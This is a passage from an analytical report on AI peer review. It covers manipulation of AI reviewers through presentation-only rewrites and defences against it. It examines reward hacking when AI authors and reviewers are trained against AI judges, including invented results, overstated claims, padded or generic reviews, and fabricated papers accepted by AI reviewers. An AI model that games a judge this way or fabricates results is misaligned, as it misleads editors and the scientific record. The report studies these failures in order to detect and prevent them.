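| No comparison with related measures | Explained why one was impractical | Milder criticism that still noted the gap |
| Theory not rigorous | Restated a known result as a formal proposition | Milder criticism |
| No analysis of computing cost | Added one to the discussion | Criticism gone |
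| No clear guidance for users | Expanded the discussion | Praise for practical usefulness |

The last two rows partly support the objection. Rewriting alone can add an analysis of compute requirements or advice for users, so a fair reviewer might well drop those criticisms. Yang and colleagues overstate their case by counting this as manipulation too.

The first two rows are much harder to defend. The second review praised "comprehensive experimental validation", although the rewrite only described the same two datasets differently. The close agreement with an existing measure was a reason to doubt that the paper contributed anything, and the rewrite added no result to address that doubt. The reviewer presented the author's description of the evidence as an assessment of it.

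This is only one paper, which the researchers picked as an illustration, but the other experiments support the same conclusion. When Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, successful attacks raised the ratings for soundness and contribution more than the rating for presentation. The new abstracts were also slightly less predictable to another language model, a rough sign that they were not simply more fluent. In 15.8 percent of the rounds in which Yang and colleagues raised a paper's score, the criticism also became more severe. A reviewer who had merely understood the paper better should not usually find worse flaws and still raise its score.

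None of these experiments included the most direct test, in which human experts review both versions without knowing which is the original. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. Li, Zhang and colleagues define their attack as one that leaves expert judgment of the paper unchanged, but do not have experts confirm this. If experts raised their scores as much as the models did, the objection would be largely right.

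For now, manipulation is easiest to distinguish from better writing when a revision makes the paper less accurate. For example, a revision might falsely claim that the paper is the first to address a problem. One strategy available to Yang and colleagues' agent was to delete direct admissions that the experiments were insufficient, which would also mislead human readers. Conferences can treat false claims and concealed limitations as misconduct without asking whether the author meant to influence an AI reviewer.

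### Why filters fail, and what else might work

A presentation-only revision contains no invisible text or instructions to the model, so a filter for hidden instructions finds nothing. A detector of AI-written text might flag it, but would also flag honest papers whose authors used a chatbot to improve their English, which many conferences allow. Comparing drafts would reveal what changed, but a conference normally sees only the submitted version. Seeing both versions might not be enough, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another, depending on the research behind it.

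A conference could limit how often authors may consult its AI reviewer before submitting. This would hinder the most effective searches, since Yang and colleagues' agent used up to 24 reviews of revised versions and the usual search over abstracts used 120. It would do less against paper laundering, which needs only one review. Authors can also practise on a public model, and the resulting revisions still raise the score somewhat when a different model reviews the paper.

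Averaging the scores of several different models should reduce the gains from rewriting. Revisions gained less with models not used in the search, and the AI reviewers in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues differed in how strongly they reacted to the same rewrite, and sometimes in which direction. Averaging would not remove the gains, because the models share some preferences. In the data of Baumann and colleagues, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. An author could also run the search against several models at once.

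Yang and colleagues recommend that, before deploying an AI reviewer, organisers revise the presentation of some test papers and check whether its scores change. Baumann and colleagues also want such systems to pass tests against laundering before they influence decisions. Testing is probably the most useful of the proposals because it measures the problem directly. The test needs repeated reviews of unedited papers as a control, as in *Review Arcade*, or random variation will look like an effect of the edits. It also needs papers that differ in quality, because otherwise a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would pass.

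Stricter instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points on average in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, but they did not consistently make the models less sensitive to rhetoric.

If AI reviews contain no numerical scores, an author has no simple number to maximise and an editor can't sort papers by one. An author can still ask another model which of two written reviews is more favourable, and Yang and colleagues used this comparison in their search alongside the scores. Authors can also still influence what a written review says, and if it leaves out a criticism, the editor may never see it.

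Yang and colleagues also suggest that an AI reviewer should rate soundness from the methods, experiments and results before it considers the writing. This should weaken attacks that change only the abstract or introduction. It would help less against changes to how a paper presents its evidence, because authors describe their evidence in the results section too. Changes of this kind moved scores the most in the rhetoric experiment.

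## AI authors and AI reviewers optimised against an AI judge

In the strict sense, reward hacking means that a model learns to get higher scores from a judge, here another AI model, without doing its task any better. The judge may score papers to train an AI author, or reviews to train an AI reviewer. Training on these scores can change everything the model writes afterwards, whereas an author who revises a paper for a better score changes only that paper.

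### How a judge's mistake becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually also want the model to stay close to its starting point, so that it keeps writing sensible text. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- *x* is the task, such as a topic to write about or a manuscript to review, and *y* is what the model writes.
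- *r(x, y)* is the judge's score, called the reward, and *E* is its average over many tasks and outputs.
- *π* is the model in training, and *π₀* is a frozen copy from before the training.
- *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models have moved apart. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that *π* and *π₀* give to an output *π* has written. It is zero if the models are identical.
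- *β* sets how heavily the objective penalises that distance.

The formula contains the judge's score but not the output's quality, so training rewards the judge's mistakes as much as its correct verdicts. The ideal solution gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). If the judge wrongly gives one of two equally good outputs an extra point, training multiplies the odds of that output over the other by exp(1/β).

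Suppose a model overstates its results in 10 percent of its papers, and the judge gives those papers one point more than equally good, honest ones. The table shows how often the model would overstate its results once fully trained.

| Penalty β | Papers that overstate their results |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. A strong penalty would also prevent much of the improvement the developer wants.

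A developer can get a similar effect without training by generating many outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This selection favours outputs that the judge overrates, whether through a systematic fault or by chance.

### A paper-writing model trained on review scores

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built an early training loop of this kind for scientific papers. Their judge, CycleReviewer, learned from ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. It simulates several reviewers and averages their scores. The AI author, CycleResearcher, first learned to write from about 12,700 accepted machine-learning papers. The loop then ran as follows:

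1. CycleResearcher received the reference list of a recent paper, with abstracts, and wrote three new papers based on it.
2. It invented the experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed the training.
3. CycleReviewer scored the three papers.
4. Training made the highest-scoring paper more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.
5. The updated model wrote new papers, and the process began again.

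The training method compares the two papers directly, without a frozen copy of the starting model. This saves memory but removes the penalty in the formula above. As a safeguard, Weng and colleagues instead added a term that trains the model to reproduce the winning papers. Without this term, the text became repetitive and full of errors, and the average score fell to 4.91 out of 10.

With the safeguard, papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher scored 5.36, up from 5.12 before reinforcement learning. CycleReviewer gave human-written preprints 5.24 and accepted conference papers 5.69. Because CycleReviewer also supplied the training rewards, the 0.24-point gain could mean that the papers were better or only that they were better adapted to CycleReviewer.

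Selection had a much larger effect than training. When the researchers generated 100 papers and kept the highest-scoring one, the average score rose to 7.02, well above that of accepted papers. As with the best of ten rewrites, that increase alone is not evidence of quality, because a judge that scored 100 papers at random with a standard deviation of 0.66 points would produce the same increase.

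Three experts in language processing then each read ten papers selected in this way, without author names, and scored them by the ICLR guidelines. Their scores averaged 4.8, compared with 5.5 for real ICLR 2024 submissions and 6.4 for accepted ones. The AI judge had ranked the selected papers above accepted papers.

This is good evidence that the judge overrated the papers it had selected, though three people are a small panel. They may have been stricter than ordinary reviewers, because their instructions told them to look for flaws in the experiments. The check does not show how much of the gap came from training, since the experts did not score papers from the untrained model or unselected papers. Each expert also scored ten papers by an older system, the AI Scientist. Those papers averaged 3.6, so the experts rated CycleResearcher's papers higher.

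Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their author model could exploit loopholes in the judge, for example by focusing on superficial aspects of writing or repeating patterns that score well. They attribute this risk to the judge staying fixed while the author model changes, and plan to update both together. Updating the judge would help only if someone supplied correct verdicts on the new papers, because otherwise it would learn nothing about the tricks it had missed.

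Even a frequently updated judge could not check invented results. The model can invent a 10 percent improvement as easily as a 2 percent one, so the loop favours inventing the larger one. CycleReviewer predicts the scores of human-written papers with an average error of 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for individual human reviewers. But most of those papers reported experiments that had been run, so this accuracy may not carry over to papers with invented results.

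### Fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested how AI reviewers respond to papers with no research behind them. Given a topic, an agent based on GPT-5 invented data, made figures from the data and wrote a complete paper. It used either one or all five of the study's strategies for making the paper convincing. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their overall scores.

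They used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one, 7 out of 10, gave the acceptance rate closest to ICLR's real rate of about 32 percent. The other, 6.67, was the score above which a paper had an estimated chance of at least 50 percent of being accepted by humans. GPT-5 also checked whether each review raised concerns about the paper's integrity.

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
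|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished, consistent presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The 82 percent figure in the paper's abstract comes from the lower threshold. With three reviewers who give whole-number scores, the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer. The stricter threshold allows a fairer comparison, and every strategy still did at least as well as genuine submissions under it. Jiang and colleagues list no version without a strategy, so part of the success may come from GPT-5's ordinary writing. The reviewers may also have given higher scores to text from a model by the same developer.

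AI reviewers often raised integrity concerns about a paper and recommended acceptance anyway. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave an acceptance-level score in 26 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the range was 50 to 100 percent, but o4-mini raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten, and its 100 percent figure, for papers with extraordinary gains, seems to rest on only about four reviews. The o3 result is more reliable because that model raised concerns much more often.

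Asking the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew at least one concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. The researchers do not report acceptance separately for real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. o3 told real papers from fabricated ones correctly 67 percent of the time, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

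BadScientist shows which weaknesses a training loop could exploit, though it is not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the agent had no information about the reviewers and received no scores from them. If such a loop used only o3's score as the reward, o3's written concerns about fabrication would not affect training. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. In training, a developer could subtract points for each concern, but the AI author might then learn to make its fabrications harder to notice.

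### Models trained to write reviews

Developers of AI reviewers have to express the quality of a review as a number, and their choice of number determines which shortcuts raise it. REMOR (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025), ReviewRL (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) and InternReviewer (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026, in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*) were trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards.

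| System | What earns reward | Shortcut this invites |
|---|---|---|
| REMOR | Sentences of eight types, including praise and criticism; words shared with the manuscript | Sentences that fit several types; long reviews that repeat the manuscript |
| ReviewRL | A score close to the human average; the required sections; an AI judge's preference | Middling scores; the judge's favourite style |
| InternReviewer | Similarity to a human review; sections and length; one or two literature searches; references found in those searches | Criticisms that fit almost any paper; real but irrelevant references |

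Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two versions of REMOR. For one, they set the reward weights by analysing which of two reviews people preferred. Word overlap with the manuscript received 8.67 of the 9 units of weight. People may have liked reviews that discussed the paper in detail, but a model can also raise the overlap by copying the paper's vocabulary. Taechoyotin and Acuna note that a perfect overlap score would require an excessively long review containing everything in the manuscript.

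The other version gave all the aspects equal weight, including praise. It scored higher than the other systems and human reviewers in the comparison on both praise (0.466) and criticism (0.273), where each score is roughly the share of sentences of that type. Taechoyotin and Acuna had set out to correct AI reviewers' tendency to overpraise, but their reward worked against that aim because a sentence of praise raised it as much as one of criticism.

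They report that both versions earned more than twice the reward of human reviews. This shows that the training worked, but the models were scored on the same reward they were trained on. A model that had learned only shortcuts to a high reward would also outscore human reviewers, who never tried to maximise it.

Zeng and colleagues observed two failures while developing ReviewRL. The model's ratings collapsed to around 6 when they began reinforcement learning without first training it on example reviews. When they rewarded only the accuracy of the rating, the reviews became generic and lacked depth.

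Both failures are consistent with how the model was rewarded. The average human score for many papers lies between 5 and 6, so a model that always answers in that range is rarely far off. The researchers attribute this collapse partly to the untrained model's tendency to overrate papers, which gave the training little useful information. In response, they trained the model first on example reviews and used fewer papers with middling scores. The second failure is a clearer case of reward hacking, since the reward depends only on the rating and not on whether the review is useful.

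To improve the text, Zeng and colleagues added an AI judge that compares each review with a reference review. Its criteria include completeness, level of detail and constructiveness, which could favour long and agreeable reviews. Language models already tend to write long reviews. In a benchmark of AI reviewers by Li, Xiong and colleagues, most models' comments on strengths and weaknesses were two to three times as long as those of human reviewers, which averaged 155 words. Zeng and colleagues used a different AI judge for the final evaluation, which guards against quirks of the first judge but not preferences that both share.

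**InternReviewer.** Su and colleagues base part of the reward on how closely a review resembles a human one in meaning, as measured by another model. Fixed rules determine the rest. They avoided using an AI judge to assess reviews directly because such assessments vary with the model and the prompt.

The length rule adds half a point for reviews of 2,000 to 10,000 characters and subtracts half a point for all others. It stops reviews from growing indefinitely, although the upper limit still allows well over 1,000 words. Another rule penalises the model for skipping the literature search or searching too often, since it might otherwise keep searching and delay writing the review.

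The factual check compares every reference in the review with the records of the model's own searches. The whole review loses a point if even one reference is missing from those records. Other rules penalise duplicate references, excessive citation and any mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list. During training, the average score on the factual check rose from −0.82 to 0.86. GPT-5.2, the best commercial model in this test, scored −0.46.

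This is an improvement, because the model cannot pass the check by inventing a plausible title. However, the check shows only that the model found the paper, not that the paper supports the criticism. A review could cite a real article for a claim the article never makes, or complain that an experiment is missing when the manuscript contains it. Su and colleagues still occasionally saw fabricated citations and misattributed claims. A paper planted in the search index would also pass the check.

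The similarity reward has a different weakness because the human review serves as the correct answer. An AI reviewer gets little reward for a valid criticism that the human missed, and is rewarded for repeating the human's mistakes. Complaining about too few comparisons or datasets is also a safe choice for almost any paper, since many reviews do so.

Su and colleagues also asked people to choose between AI and human reviews of the same papers. People preferred the AI review in 85 percent of comparisons when it came from InternReviewer, 80 percent when it came from the untrained model and 90 percent when it came from GPT-5.2. Training therefore greatly improved results on the factual check but raised human preference only slightly, if at all. All the reported rates are multiples of 5 percent, so each may rest on as few as 20 comparisons, in which case the improvement in preference would amount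 to a single comparison.

Su and colleagues suggest that their AI reviewer could provide a quality signal for AI-written manuscripts. The reviewer would then become the judge in a loop like CycleResearcher's, and an AI author could learn to exploit any faults left by the reviewer's training.

### What an independent check would have to show

For SafeReview, Xin and colleagues trained an attacker model whose insertions raised an AI reviewer's scores without any change to the research. This is the clearest demonstration that a model can learn to exploit an AI reviewer, but that model's only purpose was to attack. ReviewRL's generic reviews show that a model can also find a shortcut when its developers want useful work from it. The evidence for AI authors is less complete. CycleResearcher's selected papers disappointed human experts, but no one has shown that its training taught it a particular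 trick.

A judge that seems robust in ordinary tests may still fail when a model is trained against it. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, found that rewording abstracts according to fixed templates lowered most AI reviewers' scores on average, but a search guided by the reviewers' scores still found rewordings that raised them. Reinforcement learning also tries many outputs and favours those that score well, so a judge's average result on fixed tests is a poor guide to whether training will find ways to exploit it.

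To detect whether an AI author is exploiting the judge, experts who played no part in the training should score papers written before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the judge's scores rise and the experts' scores do not, the model has adapted to the judge. The same experts should compare selected papers with randomly chosen ones to separate the effect of selection from that of training. They should also score papers from several stages of training, because a model may improve at first and start exploiting the judge later.

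Experts cannot tell whether invented results are true just by reading them. Someone has to run the proposed experiments, including some from papers that the judge rated poorly, and check whether the higher-rated proposals produce better results. Weng and colleagues took a first step by having the AI Scientist carry out one design from CycleResearcher, but one paper is not enough to establish whether the judge's scores predict better results.

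People can favour longer reviews just as an AI judge can, as they did with the padded reviews at NeurIPS, so their preferences alone are not enough to evaluate an AI reviewer. Experts should instead compare reviews of similar length and check whether each criticism is true of the manuscript, whether it matters, and whether the cited work supports it. Papers with known errors provide another test, because a reviewer that has only learned to sound thorough should miss more of the errors.

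## Whether AI reviewers notice unsound science

Several studies have given AI reviewers papers with known errors, with no attacker involved. Their results are easy to misread, because a good record on one of these three properties says little about the others:

- *Agreement* is how closely an AI reviewer's scores or verdicts match those of human reviewers.
- *Consistency* is how similar its reviews are when it reads the same paper again.
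- *Sensitivity to evidence* is how much its review changes when the evidence no longer supports the paper's claims.

A program could score papers by counting their datasets, tables and comparisons with other methods. Papers with more experiments tend to be better, so its scores would partly agree with human scores. It would also give the same paper the same score every time. But if someone rewrote a paper's conclusion so that the experiments contradicted it, the score would not change.

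A language model could agree with human reviewers without judging whether a paper's evidence is sound. In ordinary papers, sound evidence tends to go together with clear writing and thorough experiments, so a test on ordinary papers can't show which of these the model responds to. To find out, researchers have to make the evidence unsound and leave the rest of the paper unchanged.

AI and human review scores often agree only modestly. Baumann and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.15 between them. In the benchmark by Li, Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than humans did on a 10-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower at the two ICLR rounds. GPT-5.4 may still have disagreed with humans more widely about individual papers, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out in the average.

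### Breaking the support for a claim

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran the most direct test of whether AI reviewers are sensitive to evidence. They took 133 accepted papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences and treated each paper's argument as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings the paper claims as its contribution. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract this chain and then edit the paper to break one link.

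| What the edit changes | How it breaks the support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | A system that beat certain earlier methods now beats all existing models |
| A conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments never produced | A 5 percent gain in accuracy now comes with an "even greater improvement of 7%" |
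| A result | Weakens or reverses a result that a conclusion depends on | A consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

This produced 391 versions with a broken argument. Almost any change to a paper can alter an AI review, so Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 control versions with harmless changes. They switched between active and passive voice or between British and American spelling, added small language mistakes, or moved captions and tables.

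Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the broken versions from ten papers and judged that 90 percent of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. They often disagreed about individual edits, so this figure is uncertain.

Twelve AI reviewers then read the originals and all 931 variants between May and July 2025. Nine used one of five general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models) with a simple reviewing prompt or the conference's guidelines. The other three were TreeReviewer, which divides the work among several agents, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which are models fine-tuned on past reviews.

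Dycke and Gurevych compared how AI reviews changed after a paper's arguments were broken with how they changed after harmless edits. A reviewer that noticed the broken arguments should have written more about soundness, made fewer positive statements and given lower scores, and the researchers measured all three. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Two were significant before the correction, about as many as chance alone would produce.

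### What the null result can support

A non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. But by a rough calculation, a study with 391 broken and 540 harmless versions could probably have detected an average difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The result is therefore strong evidence that these systems do not regularly notice such flaws and react to them.

Dycke and Gurevych compared average scores and did not count how many reviews mentioned the planted flaw, so their result does not rule out that AI reviewers sometimes notice such flaws. If a reviewer noticed one flaw in 20 and lowered the score by a point each time, its average score would fall by only 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

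To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, the researchers simulated one by paraphrasing the review of the original paper, adding a comment about the flaw and lowering the score. The difference was 1.70 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.13 for any real system. But the simulated reviewer was unrealistically consistent. After harmless edits, it repeated 96 percent of its statements, compared with 27 to 57 percent for the real systems they checked. The check is therefore weaker evidence that the method would detect a small reaction from an inconsistent reviewer.

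That low overlap is a problem in itself. The general models ran at a setting that minimizes random variation, so a model may write nearly the same review when it reads an identical file twice, but a rather different one after someone changes the spelling. Dycke and Gurevych recommend testing every AI reviewer on several harmless versions of each paper and reporting the average.

Some of the edits were also small, and an accepted paper with one exaggerated claim may not deserve a much lower score, although a careful reviewer should object to the claim. No human reviewers read the edited papers, so it is unknown how many of these flaws they would have caught. The researchers also removed appendices and truncated papers that were too long for a model, so some edited passages may not have been included in the text the AI reviewer received.

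Dycke and Gurevych's result is strong evidence about how models available in mid-2025 handle subtle breaks in an argument. Their claim that a reviewer that fails this test will also fail on real papers goes too far, because a seriously unsound paper may have larger or more widespread flaws.

### Finding errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) used real errors instead. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32. Ten models had to list the errors in each paper.

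OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1 percent of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1 percent of its alarms matched a known error (its precision). At these rates, o3 would find about 19 errors over the whole benchmark, miss the other 72, and raise roughly 315 alarms, or almost four per paper. A person checking the alarms would dismiss about 15 false ones for each real error.

SPOT counts every alarm as false unless it matches an error on its list, so the true precision could be higher. Son and colleagues had experts examine the alarms for a few papers, and the experts found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit. The false alarms resembled students' mistakes. In a chemistry paper, for example, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

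One run of o3 found 18.4 percent of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8 percent, because repeated runs often found different errors. Running the model more times also adds false alarms.

Detection depends even more on the type of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6 percent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4 percent of the duplicated images. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that earlier tests also made AI reviewers look better than they are, because a model can spot some errors from memory, such as a wrong version of a standard formula.

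### Better results with a 2026 model

A newer model did well on mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 equation and proof errors from 26 SPOT papers. The model found 16 (55.2 percent) in a single reading. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into segments, checks each one in depth and combines the reports, found 26 (89.7 percent). In one paper, the model accepted a false mathematical claim in its single reading, while PAT constructed a counterexample that undermined the main theorem.

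Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's earlier best of 21.1 percent, which overstates the progress. The earlier figure covers every type of error, including the duplicated images that o3 never found. The new test also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas SPOT also required the location to match. The researchers don't report precision, so it is unclear how many false alarms accompanied the 26 correct detections.

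A survey of ICML authors who used an earlier version of PAT before submitting their papers provides some evidence from real use. Of the 733 who responded, 35.4 percent said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, but only 64.8 percent found its feedback mostly or entirely factual. The respondents may also have been more enthusiastic about PAT than those who did not reply.

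Proofs may be unusually favourable for AI reviewers, since each step can often be checked from the page. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, concludes that AI does best on structured tasks with external checks and remains fragile on those that require scientific judgment. A model that can refute a theorem may still fail to notice that an experiment does not support a general claim.

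### Unsupported papers that passed AI review

AI-written papers provide another test, because many contain unsupported claims that nobody planted. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems descriptions of eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers and had them write their own papers. Eight of the 45 manuscripts were too short to review. A conference for AI-written research put the other 37 through its automated review, with three AI reviewers per paper, and accepted ten. One of the three was DeepReviewer, which had failed to react to broken arguments in the counterfactual study.

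Three human reviewers then assessed each of the ten papers and mostly recommended rejection. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations, so at least one reviewer objected to such claims in six or more of the papers.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, they probably missed some fabrications. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33 percent of their evaluations of papers by CycleResearcher, which invents all its results.

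The AI and human ratings for soundness had a correlation of 0.77. This is compatible with the acceptances because correlation measures only whether the ratings rise and fall together. AI reviewers can put ten weak papers in roughly the right order and still accept them all. For the overall rating, the correlation was 0.29, but with only ten papers, the true value could be anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

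### Experts' ratings of individual criticisms

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). For this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They worked on papers in their own subfields and rated whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

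GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a measure combining all three criteria, compared with 48.2 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the best-rated human, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human on every criterion. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues no human had mentioned.

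These reviewers also had access to supplementary files and to the source code, which authors had submitted for 74 percent of the papers. In one published example, the AI reviewer criticised a method for simulating molecules after reproducing a step of its code with a difficult input and getting an error.

The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms and had the model support them with quotations, while the human reviewers had written ordinary reports with no such limit. AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average and human reviews 8.8, but the human reviews included minor remarks that lowered their average quality. If the combined measure is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, a review of average length would contain about 2.5 good criticisms if GPT-5.2 wrote it and 4.2 if the best human did. This estimate is rough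 because the best-rated humans may have written shorter reviews than average.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three of them explain most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. The models did not know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of information across long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems.

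The study is good evidence that AI reviewers can make useful criticisms of real papers. However, the scientists rated only the criticisms that the reviewers made and had no list of the flaws that the reviewers missed. A reviewer could make five excellent points and overlook the one flaw that invalidates the paper, so these results are compatible with the low recall in SPOT.

### Several AI reviewers can miss the same flaw

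Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all raise the same criticisms. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, the overlap in criticisms was 21 percent between different AI reviewers and 3 percent between humans. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of this gap, since models that can name only a paper's main problems are more likely to overlap.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared embeddings of whole reviews. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews of different papers, at 0.65 compared with 0.47. Some of this similarity is only shared style, but the gap for reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers compared just the weaknesses and questions. Claude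 used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in as many as 1 percent of the human reviews.

The similarity was weaker in the reviews people submitted to ICLR 2026. Across different papers, it averaged 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, which probably adds some variety.

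Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw. If their chances are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of them will notice it. If they have exactly the same blind spots, that chance stays at 20 percent. In that case, an area chair who sees three reviews without a serious objection may be far too confident in the paper.

### What an "accept" verdict is worth

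An AI reviewer that is right more often than not can still give misleading verdicts. Suppose, as an example, that exactly 25 percent of 2,000 submissions deserve acceptance, and that the reviewer accepts 69 percent of those (its sensitivity) and rejects 69 percent of the rest (its specificity).

| | Deserves acceptance | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepts | 345 | 465 | 810 |
| AI rejects | 155 | 1,035 | 1,190 |
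| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Only 345 of the 810 "accept" verdicts are right, or about 43 percent. Weak papers are three times as common as good ones, so even with a moderate error rate the reviewer accepts more weak papers than good ones. The "reject" verdicts are right 87 percent of the time, mostly because weak papers are so common. A program that rejected everything would be useless, yet it would judge 75 percent of the papers correctly, compared with 69 percent for this reviewer.

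An "accept" from the AI still raises the chance that a paper deserves acceptance from 25 to 43 percent. An area chair could reasonably use the verdict alongside other reviews, but it would be a poor sole basis for a decision. If the AI correctly judged 90 percent of the papers that deserve acceptance and 90 percent of those that don't, 75 percent of its "accept" verdicts would be right.

### Why their reliability remains uncertain

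The example assumes that someone knows which papers deserve acceptance. In practice, researchers often use past decisions as the correct answer, and those are very noisy. As Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Even a perfect AI reviewer would therefore often disagree with the official decision.

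SPOT contains only errors that someone noticed and the authors admitted, and these may be easier to find than errors still hidden in the literature. Planting errors gives a test a known answer, but as Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge, planted errors probably differ from the mistakes researchers really make.

A model may also have been trained on the test papers. SPOT uses papers from 2024 onwards to reduce this risk, but this helps less with newer models, whose training data may include the papers, the retraction notices or the benchmark itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's better results could partly reflect this. Memorisation could also have contributed to Dycke and Gurevych's null result, since a model that has memorised a published paper might judge that version instead of the one it is given. Their method can produce new test cases from unpublished papers, which would remove this doubt.

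Most tests use papers whose authors were not trying to influence an AI reviewer. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that such tests can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be once authors adapt to them.

The expert study took 469 hours of annotation, and newer models were available by the time it came out. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, which applies the experts' criteria automatically so that researchers can test each new model quickly, though an automatic grader can consistently miss certain kinds of problems. On a measure that combines precision and recall, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5 percent and GPT-5.4 41.4 percent.

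The counterfactual test is easy to repeat, since each broken version took about two minutes to make. A repeat would be more informative if it included current models, counted how often reviews mentioned the planted flaw, and gave the same edited papers to human reviewers who did not know about the edits.

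## AAAI-26's official AI reviews and the dispute over how much AI should decide

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used an official AI reviewer at its 2026 conference, but the reviewer gave no scores. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who designed and ran the pilot, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system wrote all the reviews in less than 24 hours for less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

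AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, each paper had at least two human reviews and the AI review, and senior committee members could read all of them before deciding which papers to reject. The remaining papers received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to every review, including the AI's.

### How the system wrote a review

1. Software converted the PDF into structured text with OCR, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. The model received both versions.
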